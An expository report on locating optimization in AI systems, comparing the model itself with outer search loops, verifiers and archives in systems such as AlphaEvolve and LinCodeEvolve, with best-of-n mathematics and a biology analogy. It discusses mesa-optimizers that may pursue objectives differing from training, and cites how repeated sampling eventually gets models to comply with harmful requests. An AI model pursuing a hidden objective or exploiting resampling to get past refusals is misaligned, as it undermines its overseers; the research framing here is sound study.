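# Where the optimization in an AI system lies: in the model or in the search and selection around it

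## What it means to locate optimization, and where it can happen in an AI system

Optimization is the process of reaching an outcome that ranks high, by some standard, among many possible outcomes. This can happen in more than one place in an AI system. A large language model, a neural network that generates text, may give a good answer on the first try because training has made good answers likely. A program around the model may instead request a thousand answers, test each one and keep the best one. Someone who sees only the final answer will have trouble telling which process produced it. The difference matters to AI safety because arguments about what an AI system aims at, or would do with more power, usually assume that some identifiable part of the system does the aiming.

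In this report, the *model* is the trained neural network alone, meaning its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the distribution of outputs it gives for a prompt. An *outer loop* is any process outside the model that calls it repeatedly and compares, keeps, combines or feeds back its outputs. A *verifier* is whatever scores or checks those outputs, such as a test suite, a proof checker or a person. The *scaffold* is the program around the model that supplies prompts, tools, memory and the order of calls, and it may contain an outer loop.

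*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reports a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications of single numbers, one fewer than the method Volker Strassen published in 1969. Nobody had improved on Strassen's method in this setting for 56 years. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, is an *evolutionary coding agent*: language models propose changes to a program, a verifier scores the changed program, and an archive determines which programs seed the next proposals. It typically uses thousands of model outputs, but users receive only the best program. The winning matrix program took 15 successive changes to reach.

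Several parts of the process helped optimize the 48-multiplication method. Google's Gemini models wrote the changes, and the scoring and the archive filtered out those that did not help. The winning program is itself a numerical search, which starts from random numbers and adjusts them step by step until they describe a valid multiplication method. The verifier runs that search from several random starting points and scores the program on the best result and the share of starting points that reached it. The numerical search therefore runs inside a search over programs, and both levels select for the best results. People chose the problem, wrote the scoring function and supplied the first program. Novikov and colleagues describe the division of labor as a human defining "What?" and the system figuring out "How?". That is a fair description, but it groups the models, the archive and the numerical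 search together under "How?".

### Optimization as hitting a small target

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a measure that works the same way for all of these candidates. It needs a preference ordering, which ranks the possible outcomes from worse to better, and a baseline, which gives the probability of each outcome when nothing is optimizing. Add up the baseline probability of every outcome at least as good as the one that occurred, and call the sum p. Then

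optimization power in bits = log₂(1/p).

If a random draw has a one in a thousand chance of matching or beating an outcome, that outcome counts for about 10 bits of optimization. A one in a million chance counts for about 20 bits. Each further bit halves the chance.

The amount of optimization we measure depends heavily on the baseline. FunSearch, the predecessor of AlphaEvolve, set a record in the cap set problem, which asks for the largest collection of points in a certain grid with no three in a line. In eight dimensions it reached 512 points. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) puts the number of possible collections there at around 3 to the power 1,600. Compared with a blind draw from that space, the whole system's result could count for as much as 2,500 bits. Compared with one complete run of FunSearch,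 it counts for only about 5 bits, because *Using Reasoning Models to Generate Search Heuristics that Solve Open Instances* (2025) reports that 4 runs out of 140 reached 512 points, each after generating 2.5 million candidate programs. Those 5 bits measure only what somebody adds by launching many runs and keeping a good one.

The later paper *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) reviews several proposed measures that use an explicit baseline, a default distribution that can represent what one expects to happen if nobody acts or if somebody takes a default action. For an AI system, the obvious baseline is the *base distribution*, the probabilities with which the model produces its outputs before any outer loop selects among them.

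Readers of Yudkowsky's post objected that his formula doesn't count trials, which matters for outer loops. A process that succeeds on its first attempt gets the same number of bits as one that needs a million attempts to reach the same outcome. Yudkowsky also took a very improbable good outcome as strong evidence that some optimization process produced it. That seems right for the 48-multiplication method, but it doesn't help determine whether the optimization lay in Gemini, the archive or the numerical search.

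Yudkowsky touched on the problem of locating optimization with the example of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Its programmers did their optimizing once, when they wrote the program, but the program has to find good moves in every game. Someone asking how impressive its victories are will tend to credit them all to the programming, while someone following a single game will see the machine sorting through moves. Measuring optimization in bits does not by itself settle which way to count.

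### Selection and control

The measure takes the space of possibilities as given. *Selection vs Control* (Abram Demski, 2019) argued that this space differs in kind from one process to another, and that people had been using the word "optimizer" for two different ideas.

*Selection* generates explicit alternatives, evaluates them and keeps some. A typical search algorithm builds a candidate, gets feedback on its quality, tries again, and finally outputs one choice. Bad candidates along the way do no harm, since only the final output counts. The simplest case is a one-time filter that lets some things through and stops others. *Control* uses feedback to steer along a single path, without trying out the alternatives. Demski's standard example is a heat-seeking missile, which has sensors and fins but only one flight, so every correction matters.

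The bits of optimization are therefore much easier to compute for selection, because the candidates and the scoring rule already exist and we can compare the output with a random candidate. For a controller such as a guided missile, someone first has to decide what the missile could have done and what an unguided missile would have done. Without those choices, there is no space of outcomes in which the target is a small region.

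Demski ran through a series of objects to show how the two ideas come apart:

| Object | Senses and corrects | Represents its target | Compares alternatives as it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | no | no | no |
| Thermostat | yes | usually, as the set temperature | no |
| Plant | yes | not apparently | no |
| Guided missile | yes | yes, in a simple model of the world | probably not; it follows formulas |
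| Chess program | yes | yes | yes, a great many moves |

The chess program is a controller from the outside, because it plays one game and every move counts, but internally it performs selection. Demski thinks this is a common pattern, since the best known way to build a very strong controller is to put a search inside it. Controllers can also sit inside a search. Engineers search for good controllers, for example by training a robot's neural network in a simulator. A good search also needs something like a controller to decide which candidate to evaluate next, because each evaluation takes time that can't be recovered. Brute force is enough when evaluation takes almost no time, but the longer each evaluation takes, the more the search depends on choosing good candidates early.

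Demski did not formally define the difference between selection and control. The best test he could find, whether only the end result counts or every step does, wrongly classifies natural selection as control. He came to suspect that selection and control are kinds of analysis more than kinds of object. That view suits language models well. Producing a single answer looks like control, because the model writes one piece of text after another, each piece constrains the next, and the reader gets one answer. If the same model runs in a loop that draws a thousand answers and keeps one, the whole system is clearly performing selection.

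### The definition of an optimizer by internal search

Demski was replying to a stricter definition. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) counts a system as an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Whether a system qualifies depends on the algorithm it runs, not on how well its behavior serves some end.

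A bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because it runs no algorithm, considers no alternatives and contains no representation of water staying put. The person who designed it did the searching, by considering possible ways to close a bottle. One can always invent an objective that the cap satisfies perfectly, namely behaving like a bottle cap, but this doesn't show that the cap is optimizing anything.

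Training counts as an optimizer under this definition because it searches through possible weights for those that score well. The trained network usually does not count, but if it runs its own search against an objective of its own, Hubinger and colleagues call it a *mesa-optimizer*. That objective may differ from the one used in training.

Demski objected that the definition, by requiring internal search, excludes everything in the middle of the table, including controllers that could push the world quite hard towards a bad outcome without ever comparing two plans. Hubinger and colleagues partly concede this in a footnote. They worry about optimization towards a coherent but unsafe objective. They assume that search is enough to produce coherent objectives, but say it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient. If search is not necessary, even a clear finding that a model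 does no internal search would not show that the model is harmless.

The definition also leaves open what counts as the system. AlphaEvolve as a whole clearly meets the definition, since it searches through programs using a scoring function written explicitly in its code. This does not settle whether Gemini alone meets it.

### The parts of one system

LinCodeEvolve, from the Swiss university EPFL, is documented well enough to examine part by part. In *Evolving Towards Better Codes*, Seddas, Shashkov and colleagues (2026) used it to search for binary linear codes, which protect messages against errors. An [n, k, d] code turns a k-bit message into an n-bit codeword, and any two codewords differ in at least d places. A larger d lets the receiver correct more errors. The public database CodeTables records the largest d achieved for each n and k. LinCodeEvolve produced seven codes that beat the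 database, and codes derived from them brought the number of improved entries to 22. Markus Grassl, who maintains the database, independently checked the constructions.

The earliest comparisons took place before the project began, in the training of the language model. Gradient descent calculates how the model's error would change with each weight and moves the weights in the direction that lowers it. Reinforcement learning scores sampled outputs and shifts the weights so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. LinCodeEvolve keeps the weights fixed, so training shaped the model's proposals, but the results of the search never changed the model. EvoTune, whose search loop LinCodeEvolve follows, does use program scores to train the model. Training can also make search unnecessary. *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* (Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta, 2026) applied AlphaEvolve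 to Ramsey numbers, another family of problems about finding large structures. The two smallest cases needed no search because the model had memorized the answers and wrote them out.

Optimization could also happen within a single forward pass, the one run through the network that produces probabilities for the next piece of text. The network could in principle compare several constructions in its internal activations without the output showing it. Such internal search is possible. Hubinger and colleagues cite TreeQN, a network that researchers designed to run a tree search over its internal representations of future states. Whether an ordinary language model does anything similar is an empirical question.

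Written reasoning is easier to inspect. LinCodeEvolve's main way of generating a proposal uses three model calls in a row. The first diagnoses the current code and suggests a move. The second compares several ways to construct a better code and commits to one in a structured plan. The third writes a program that carries out the plan. The second call is, or at least reads like, selection in Demski's sense, but nothing outside the model scores the rejected approaches. The scaffold checks that the plan is complete, but not that the mathematics is sound.

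The resulting program then runs its own search. A model call takes minutes and an exact evaluation takes seconds, so Seddas and colleagues want each program to try many candidate codes per run. The program can call 87 hand-written routines, which range from general search methods to constructions from the coding-theory literature. This inner search is easy to overlook, but it can do most of the optimization. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) reports ten new records for fitting circles into a space after only 14 rounds of model proposals. Eight rounds improved the program, five did not, and one returned no code. Fourteen rounds allow very little selection, but the programs ran heavy numerical searches, and the model kept improving the search method.

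When people talk about an outer loop, they usually mean repeated sampling. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues, 2026) reports at least 300 proposals for each of 51 problems, more than 15,000 in all, with the highest-scoring program kept each time. The results included three exact values that nobody had determined before. On seven problems with known answers, the method matched four and fell short on three. Repeated sampling only helps if the samples differ, and Seddas and colleagues found that their model often returned the code it had been given, so LinCodeEvolve has to detect and exclude these copies.

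The verifier in LinCodeEvolve is exact. For k = 21, it accounts for all of the roughly two million codewords, finds the minimum distance d, and counts the codewords at that distance. Because d is a whole number, many candidates tie, and favoring those with fewer codewords at the minimum lets the search make progress between one value of d and the next. A program's own statements about its result don't affect its score.

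The scores feed an archive of up to 96 programs, one per distinct code. The archive starts with eight largely separate populations, each favoring its own type of construction, and programs migrate between them every six generations. The system compares the programs in the archive and chooses which will seed further proposals. In other systems, market prices could determine whose proposals count. Economists have obtained surprisingly efficient markets even from simulated traders that bid at random within a budget.

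The researchers also narrowed the search considerably before the first model call. For k = 21, the database showed the same best distance, 64, at every length from 165 to 173. They took such a plateau as a sign that somebody might have padded an old code with zeros, leaving the extra positions unused. They worked out from the algebra that 170, which is twice 85, was a natural length for a "quasi-cyclic" code, in which rotating every block of a codeword by one place gives another codeword, and they suggested starting there. Five of the seven record codes grew from cores of that length and type, and a sixth matches a similar suggestion for length 189.

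People also decide which run to report. Romera-Paredes and colleagues wrote that for some problems they ran several experiments to get their best results. *Evolution or Illusion* (2026) treats the number of runs as a hidden part of the budget, because the total number of proposals is the number of independent runs multiplied by the iterations in each. Yet researchers usually run each method one to three times and rank methods on those results. On one task, the search strategy that came last with a single run came first with forty. Even an undisputed record is hard to interpret without knowing how many runs it took.

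### Three questions in one

"Where is the optimization?" runs together three questions, and LinCodeEvolve gives each of them a different answer.

One way to locate optimization is to find where the system compares alternatives. In LinCodeEvolve, this happens in the written plans, inside the generated programs and in the archive, and perhaps within the forward pass.

Another question is which part the result depends on. A component can compare thousands of alternatives and still be replaceable. For the code with n = 172 and k = 21, LinCodeEvolve reached a distance of 66. Seddas and colleagues also prompted GPT-6 Astra, a strong OpenAI model, directly, and their best code had distance 65. The old record was 64, so direct prompting would have broken it as well. For n = 200 both approaches reached 77, one better than the old record, though LinCodeEvolve's code had fewer codewords at the minimum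 distance. These are only two cases, and Seddas and colleagues grant that more attempts at direct prompting might have closed the gap. Still, on these two targets LinCodeEvolve's loop seems to account for only the last part of the improvement.

The remaining question is where the system represents the target. This is separate from comparison, since the thermostat holds a set temperature without comparing candidates. In LinCodeEvolve, the exact target is a few lines of scoring code, but the prompts also state the distance to beat, so the model receives a description of what counts as success. FunSearch gave its model much less information about the target. Its prompt consisted mainly of two earlier programs in order of score, labeled as successive versions, followed by the opening line of the next version. A model can continue that series without representing cap sets or records as a goal,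 in which case the target is represented almost entirely in the verifier.

The next sections cover comparison first, by measuring how much selection a loop supplies, and then dependence, by swapping parts and assigning credit. After that, they turn to the target and the attempts to find search and objectives inside the model. Much of what one can say about goals and power-seeking depends on the target.

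## Measuring how much selection a sampling loop adds

The simplest outer loop is *best-of-n*, which draws n outputs from the model for one prompt, scores them and keeps the highest-scoring one. If the verifier is perfect, meaning a higher score always indicates a better output, the loop's contribution depends only on n and the base distribution. This makes it fairly easy to calculate.

### What n samples buy

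Each output the model could produce for a prompt has a position u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the base distribution that scores lower. An output at u = 0.99 scores higher than 99% of what the model produces. A single sample is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the task or scoring scale.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) uses a symmetry argument to find where the best of n samples is expected to fall in the base distribution. If we draw n + 1 samples, give n to the loop and set one aside, each is equally likely to be the best, assuming no scores tie. The one set aside therefore beats the loop's pick with probability 1/(n + 1), which is also the expected share of the base distribution that scores higher than the pick. On average, 10% of the model's outputs score higher than the best of 9 samples,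 and 0.1% score higher than the best of 999.

Another common measure is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which expresses how far the loop has moved the whole distribution of outputs. For each output, work out how many times more likely the loop makes it than the model alone does, then average the logarithm of that factor over the outputs the loop returns. The pick lies below position u only if all n samples do, which happens with probability uⁿ. The slope of that curve, n·uⁿ⁻¹, is the factor we need. It equals n at the very top of the line and is close to zero in the middle. Averaging its logarithm gives

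divergence = ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u) = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The last step uses the fact that ln u averages −1/n for the best of n samples. For a single sample, −ln u follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the smallest of n such values has mean 1/n.

At n = 1,000 the divergence is about 5.9 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), or 8.5 bits. Yudkowsky's formula, applied to a top fraction of 1/1,001, gives about 10 bits. The two differ because best-of-n doesn't always return an output from the model's top thousandth. About 37% of batches of 1,000 contain no such output, and the loop then returns a worse one.

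Beirami and colleagues proved that the divergence formula, which researchers had often treated as exact, is only an upper bound, and it can be a loose one when outputs repeat. Suppose a model has two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. The loop can at most double the chance of the good one, which is 1 bit, however many samples it draws, but the formula's value keeps growing with n. Beirami and colleagues found the same problem with a real model on prompts that allow little variety, such as a question about the capital of France, where the formula overestimates the divergence even at around 20 samples.

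### Why the gains slow down

| Samples (n) | Expected share of outputs better than the pick | Divergence, in bits | Expected gain if scores are normally distributed, in standard deviations | Chance of catching a 1-in-1,000 output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 5.2 | 2.5 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 8.5 | 3.2 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 11.8 | 3.9 | over 99.9% |

Symmetry also explains the slowdown. The tenth sample has a one in ten chance of being the best so far, and the thousandth has a one in a thousand chance. A run of 1,000 samples therefore sets a new best about 7.5 times on average, counting the first sample. The next 1,000 samples add only about 0.7 new bests on average.

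The best raw score grows even more slowly if scores follow a normal distribution, because very high scores are so rare. Su (2025) shows that the expected maximum of n draws approaches √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean. It does so slowly, and at n = 1,000 the formula gives 3.7 while the true value is 3.2. Going from a thousand samples to a million adds only about 1.6 standard deviations.

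These gains are multiples of the spread in the model's outputs, so a sampling loop adds little to a model that gives almost the same answer every time.

### The ceiling at 1/p

The factor n·uⁿ⁻¹ never exceeds n, so best-of-n can make any output at most n times as likely as it was before. This limits what a loop can recover. If the model produces an acceptable output with probability p, the chance that n samples include at least one is

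1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each sample succeeds with a small probability p, the chance of at least one success is about 63% with 1/p samples and about 95% with 3/p. Each extra sample helps less than the one before it, because it matters only if all the earlier ones failed. A loop that keeps sampling until it succeeds needs 1/p draws on average. A thousand samples therefore have about a 63% chance of finding a one-in-a-thousand output, but only about a one-in-a-million chance of finding a one-in-a-billion output. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that best-of-n returns only outputs the base model has already produced.

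A plateau in a loop's results is hard to interpret. Beirami and colleagues constructed an artificial model with 200 possible outputs, in which the best has probability 1 in 100,000, the second best 1 in 1,000 and the third best 1 in 10. As the number of samples grows, the divergence levels off, climbs again at around 1,000 samples, levels off, and climbs again at around 100,000. Someone who stopped at 500 samples might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the model could not produce anything better.

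Lei, Hsu and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Better-N*, start from the same limit, that no way of selecting among a model's samples will find good outputs if the model gives them negligible probability. Their system changes what the model proposes by retrieving high-scoring examples relevant to the question, having the model rewrite them in the style the task requires, and putting them into the prompt. In tests on safety and mathematical reasoning, this gave better results from the same number of samples, and the same results from fewer. The examples raise p, so the loop needs less selection to reach a given result.

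*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) gives a theoretical bound that includes the same limit. One of the bound's two terms measures how much of the target the base model leaves uncovered after n samples. The other grows with n and with the verifier's errors, so drawing more samples can make the result worse when the verifier is flawed.

### Dividing the bits between model and loop

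In an invented example, only 1 in 2⁶⁰ random programs meets a certain programming target. A language model that has read the task meets it with 1 in 2¹⁰ (1,024) of its samples. A loop that draws samples and tests them until one passes takes about 1,000 draws.

The result amounts to 60 bits of optimization relative to random programs. The model succeeds in about 1 of 1,024 attempts, and the loop supplied 10 bits by making a success likely. The model supplied the other 50, because its samples hit the target 2⁵⁰ times as often as random programs do. A thousand random programs would have roughly a one in 10¹⁵ chance of including a success.

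The loop's 10 bits are a more reliable figure than the model's 50, which would change with the programming language or length limit used to define a random program. The 10 bits depend only on how often the model succeeds without the loop, which anyone with access to the model and a verifier can measure. The model's 50 bits also include whatever the prompt contributed. If the same model hit the target only once in 2²⁰ samples before someone added helpful examples to the prompt, 10 of those 50 bits belong to the scaffold.

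The number of samples is a poor substitute for this measurement. If the loop still draws 1,000 samples but the model hits the target half the time, the loop supplies 1 bit and nearly all of its samples are wasted. If the model instead hits the target once in 2³⁰ samples and a loop of 1,000 finds it anyway, the result is 30 bits measured from the base distribution, but 1,000 draws account for only about 10 of them. The other 20 bits come from either luck of about one in a million or many other runs that nobody reported.

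### When rounds build on one another

So far every sample has been independent of the others, but many outer loops work in rounds, putting the best output yet into the next prompt. This changes the upper limit on how much selection the loop can add.

Suppose a program can reach the invented target through six successive improvements, and the model finds each one in 1 of 1,024 attempts when given the previous one. Making all six at once, with the same odds for each, would take the model about 2⁶⁰ samples. A loop that keeps each improvement before looking for the next needs about 6 × 1,024, or roughly 6,100. Those 6,100 samples supply 60 bits of selection over six rounds, whereas a single batch of the same size could supply at most about 12.6. Selection accumulates because each round starts from the previous round's result, which is how evolutionary coding agents such as AlphaEvolve can reach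 programs that no single model output would contain.

This works only if the verifier scores partial progress. A test that only passes or fails the finished program gives the same result for the first improvement as for a useless change, so the loop has no basis for keeping the improvement. The model's contribution depends on how well random edits would have done in its place. If they also found each improvement once in 1,024 tries, all the optimization came from the loop.

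Feedback can also help without any selection. A model that reads an error message and repairs the bug has generated one path and corrected it, which is control in Demski's sense. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) explicitly excludes such methods from its analysis. The formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ assumes that each attempt is a fresh draw with the same chance of success, and code repair guided by test results breaks that assumption. The formula is still a useful baseline for these systems because it gives the success rate to expect if the feedback had no effect.

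### Measured success curves

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) drew wide attention to how much repeated sampling alone could add. It tested DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, a coding model, on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues with tests as the verifier. The model solved 15.9% of the issues with one sample each and 56% with 250 samples each, while the best single-attempt system of the day solved 43%. Those scores are long out of date, but the way the solve rate rose with more samples prompted a good deal of later work.

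Averaged over a benchmark, the failure rate fell roughly as a power law, n⁻ᵇ, where n is the number of samples. This was puzzling because the failure rate on any one problem is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance that one sample succeeds, and this falls much faster, shrinking by the same proportion with every sample. If p is 1%, the failure rate halves every 69 samples. Under a power law with b = 1/2, each halving requires quadrupling the total number of samples.

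*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains where the power law comes from. The researchers examined the small Pythia language models on 128 competition mathematics problems, and repeated attempts to make Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 comply with 159 harmful requests. On each problem or request, the failure rate fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. The average failure rate followed a power law because a few problems had extremely small p. The loop solves the easy problems early, so the remaining failures are increasingly the hard ones.

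They prove that, under mild conditions, the power law appears if and only if the distribution of p across problems also follows a power law near zero. They also explain that one Llama 3 model showed no power law because every request eventually got through within the sampling budget, leaving no tail of very hard cases. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the same link between hard problems and slow growth. So the exponent of such a curve describes the base distribution, since the loop is the same simple procedure in every case.

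A single average success rate is not enough to predict how often a sampling loop will succeed. In an example from *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026), a model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Two samples per problem still solve half of them, but putting the average rate of 1/2 into the formula predicts three quarters. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that this shortcut always overstates success when problems differ in difficulty. As samples are added, the true success rate levels off at the share of problems the model can ever solve. Bay and Yearick also found almost no dependence between attempts at the same problem, which supports applying the formula to each problem separately.

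Kazdan and colleagues tested how well a small number of samples predicts the results of a much larger number. They had records of 10,000 attempts on each of 100 to 200 programming problems, mathematics problems and harmful requests, and used a small part of these to predict the success rate at up to 1,000 attempts per problem. The usual method, fitting a straight line on logarithmic scales, did badly and sometimes predicted success rates above 100%. Their own method, which estimates the spread of difficulty across problems and takes most of its samples from the hardest ones, was the most accurate across the models and datasets they tried. But 10,000 attempts per problem are too few to measure success probabilities much below 1 in 10,000, where a large loop would matter most.

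All of these curves count a problem as solved if any sample is correct, so they show what a loop could achieve with a perfect verifier. Without one, the system has to choose by some other rule. Bay and Yearick show that a vote among the samples settles on the model's most common answer within a few dozen draws, and further sampling only makes that answer more certain to win, whether or not it is correct. With an imperfect scorer, more samples can lower accuracy. In *Best-of-Tails* (2026), accuracy under best-of-n rose and then fell as the number of samples went from 1 to 1,024.

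### What to record

Anyone reporting a result from a sampling loop should first record n, the total number of samples that competed to produce it, including those from failed runs and abandoned prompts. A single batch can be expected to add at most log₂ n bits of selection.

The share of unselected samples that succeed then shows how much of that limit the loop used. These samples should come from a fresh batch with the same prompt, because the batch that produced the winner always contains at least one success and so tends to make the model look better than it is. If 8 of 8,000 fresh samples succeed, the loop supplied about 10 bits. If none of 3,000 succeeds, the model's success rate per sample is probably below 1 in 1,000, so at least 10 bits probably came from selection or luck.

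When success is a matter of degree, the full distribution of scores before selection shows how much selection the loop added. If 1 in 20 fresh samples scores at least as well as the winner, the loop added about 4 bits of selection, even if it drew a thousand samples. The distribution also shows whether the model's outputs varied enough for selection to matter.

A loop with rounds needs these records and the prompts for each round, plus two comparison runs. The first run draws the same total number of fresh samples from the first prompt, and the difference between its best result and the loop's shows how much the rounds added. The second keeps the rounds and the feedback but passes on a random proposal each time instead of the best one. If it does nearly as well as the loop, the gain came mostly from the model's response to feedback, and selection between rounds added little.

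## How biologists separate selection from adaptive response

A population can come to fit its surroundings in two ways. Individuals may change to suit their circumstances, as skin tans in sunlight. Biologists call this an *adaptive response*. Selection can produce the same fit without any individual changing, if those that happen to suit the circumstances leave more offspring. After enough generations the two processes can be hard to tell apart, because both leave nearly every individual well suited.

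The standard explanation for why wings and eyes look designed is *differential reproduction*, the fact that some individuals leave more descendants than others. Wing designs were compared through this process, not by any bird. In *The Blind Watchmaker*, Richard Dawkins (1986) illustrated how much this can achieve with a program that bred a 28-character line from *Hamlet* out of random letters. A blind draw would produce the line about once in 10⁴⁰ tries. The program repeatedly copied its current string many times with occasional errors and kept the copy closest to the line, and in one run it reached the line after 43 generations. Dawkins warned that the program is misleading in one respect, because it stores the target line, while natural selection has no stored target and works only through births and deaths.

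Fisher (1930), in *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection*, explained why changes made without foresight can improve an organism. He pictured the organism as a point in a space with one dimension for each trait, some distance from the optimum. A tiny random step brings it closer almost half the time. With 100 traits, a random step a tenth as long as the distance to the optimum helps about 31% of the time, and one as long as the whole distance helps less than once in a million. So undirected variation makes progress mainly through small steps.

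In *Blind Variation and Selective Retention in Creative Thought* (1960), the psychologist Donald Campbell extended the idea to learning and invention. He argued that any process that gains new knowledge needs a source of variation, a consistent way of selecting, and a way of keeping what it selects. By "blind" he meant that a variation is no more likely to occur when it would be right than when it would be wrong, though some variations may be more likely than others. People and animals rarely search this wastefully because they have shortcuts such as vision and memory, which Campbell thought contain knowledge gained by earlier variation and selection. A trained language model's proposals would count as a shortcut of this kind.

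### The fluctuation test

Luria and Delbrück (1943), in *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance*, found a way to tell selection from adaptive response using only the final counts of surviving bacteria. When a virus attacks a culture of *E. coli*, it kills nearly all of the cells, but a few survive and their descendants are resistant. Some biologists thought that contact with the virus made those cells resistant. Others thought that the cells had already mutated by chance and the virus merely killed the rest. Nobody could check directly, because the only way to test a bacterium for resistance was to expose it to the virus.

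The two explanations lead to different predictions about how much the number of survivors varies between cultures. If contact causes resistance, each of the many millions of bacteria in a culture has the same tiny, independent chance of becoming resistant. The number of survivors then follows a *Poisson distribution*, in which the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) equals the mean.

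If resistance arises by chance before the virus arrives, the number of resistant cells depends on when the mutation happened. A bacterium that mutates just before then leaves one resistant cell, but one that mutates ten generations earlier leaves 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Early mutations are rare because a young culture contains few cells, but each produces a large family. The two effects cancel, so on average every generation contributes the same number of resistant cells to the final count. Most cultures should therefore have few or no survivors, and an occasional one should have a huge number. Luria and Delbrück compared this to a slot machine, which usually returns less than the player puts in and occasionally pays a jackpot.

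Luria and Delbrück started each culture with only 50 to 500 bacteria, so that resistant cells were very unlikely to be present at the start, and let it grow to hundreds of millions or more. Then they spread the culture, or a sample of it, on a plate covered with virus and counted the colonies that grew over the next two days. As a control, they also took ten samples from a single culture. The counts from these samples should follow a Poisson distribution whether resistance arose before contact with the virus or in response to it, so any extra variation would have to come from the method.

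| Source of the counts | Number of counts | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples from one culture | 10 | 16.7 | 15 |
| Samples from one culture | 10 | 51.4 | 27 |
| Samples from one culture | 10 | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| Separate cultures | 20 | 11.35 | 694 |
| Separate cultures | 87 | 28.6 | 6,431 |

In the experiment with 20 separate cultures, Luria and Delbrück found no resistant colonies in 11. Three others gave 107, 64 and 35 colonies, or 206 of the 227 total. If the counts had followed a Poisson distribution with the same mean, about one culture in 85,000 would have had no colonies.

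They also calculated the mutation rate from the share of cultures with no survivors. The number of mutations per culture, unlike the number of resistant cells, follows a Poisson distribution, so if the average is m, a share e⁻ᵐ of cultures should have no mutations. In the experiment with 87 cultures, 29 had no survivors, which gives an m of about 1.1. Dividing m by the number of bacteria per culture and converting to cell divisions gives roughly three mutations per billion divisions.

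The same reasoning could help with a search program run many times. If useful proposals arise independently in the final round, their number per run should vary about as much as in a Poisson distribution. If later rounds copy and build on early lucky finds, a few runs should contain most of the useful proposals.

Luria and Delbrück's experiment gave stronger evidence against resistance arising only on contact with the virus than for it arising only by chance mutation beforehand. Their paper compared only these two explanations. *Luria-Delbrück, revisited* (Holmes, Ghafari and colleagues, 2017) reanalyzed the two largest sets of counts and confirmed that contact with the virus could not explain them alone. But a model in which some resistance arose beforehand and some on contact fitted about as well as chance mutation alone, after a penalty for its extra parameter. For one of the two data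 sets, neither model fitted well.

Bacteria can acquire resistance from contact with a virus. Some have a defense system called CRISPR, which copies pieces of the virus's DNA into their genome and uses them to recognize the virus later. Greenspan and Kukan (2024), in *The Luria-Delbrück Fluctuation Test*, point out that Luria and Delbrück's results might have been harder to interpret if they had used another strain.

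### The dispute over directed mutation

In *The origin of mutants*, Cairns, Overbaugh and Miller (1988) reopened the question by pointing out that the virus experiment could not have detected a useful response even if bacteria were capable of one. Virus resistance takes several generations to appear after the DNA changes, and the virus kills sensitive cells almost at once, so a bacterium that mutated in response to the attack would die before it became resistant. Cairns and his colleagues needed a test in which the mutation took effect immediately and cells without it survived long enough to have a chance to mutate.

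Researchers took bacteria with a defective gene for digesting lactose and spread them on plates where lactose was the only food. The cells couldn't grow, but they didn't die quickly either. Colonies that had regained the ability to use lactose kept appearing for days, about eight more per day after an initial 20. In some strains the counts looked like a mixture of two distributions, one with jackpots (unusually high counts) from mutations during growth, and one close to Poisson from mutations that seemed to arise on the plates. When the researchers added the lactose one or three days late, the new colonies appeared with the same delay. Mutations giving resistance to the amino acid valine, which had no use on these plates, did not accumulate.

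Cairns and colleagues suggested that bacteria could choose which mutations to produce. They also wrote that the issue was too important to settle with "three or four rather ambiguous experiments".

Sniegowski (1995), in *The Origin of Adaptive Mutants*, reviewed other researchers' repeats of experiments of this kind and asked whether the conditions caused the useful mutants to arise or only made them easier to recover. In one case Cairns and colleagues had cited, bacteria regained the use of lactose by deleting a stretch of viral DNA, and seemed to do so only when the sugars that made the deletion useful were present. John Mittler and Richard Lenski later found that starving bacteria made the deletion at statistically indistinguishable rates with and without the sugars. The earlier experiment had compared starving cells with the sugars to growing cells without them, so it could not separate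 the effect of starvation from that of the sugars.

Another case involved bacteria that seemed to need two mutations before they could feed on the sugar salicin. Double mutants appeared far more often than chance seemed to allow, as if the cells had made the first change in anticipation of the second. Mittler and Lenski found that many cells with only the first mutation could already grow a little on salicin. These cells multiplied, so the second mutation had many more cells in which to occur. Selection had been acting on an intermediate step that nobody had measured. Selection also acts on intermediate steps in an outer loop whose verifier scores partial progress.

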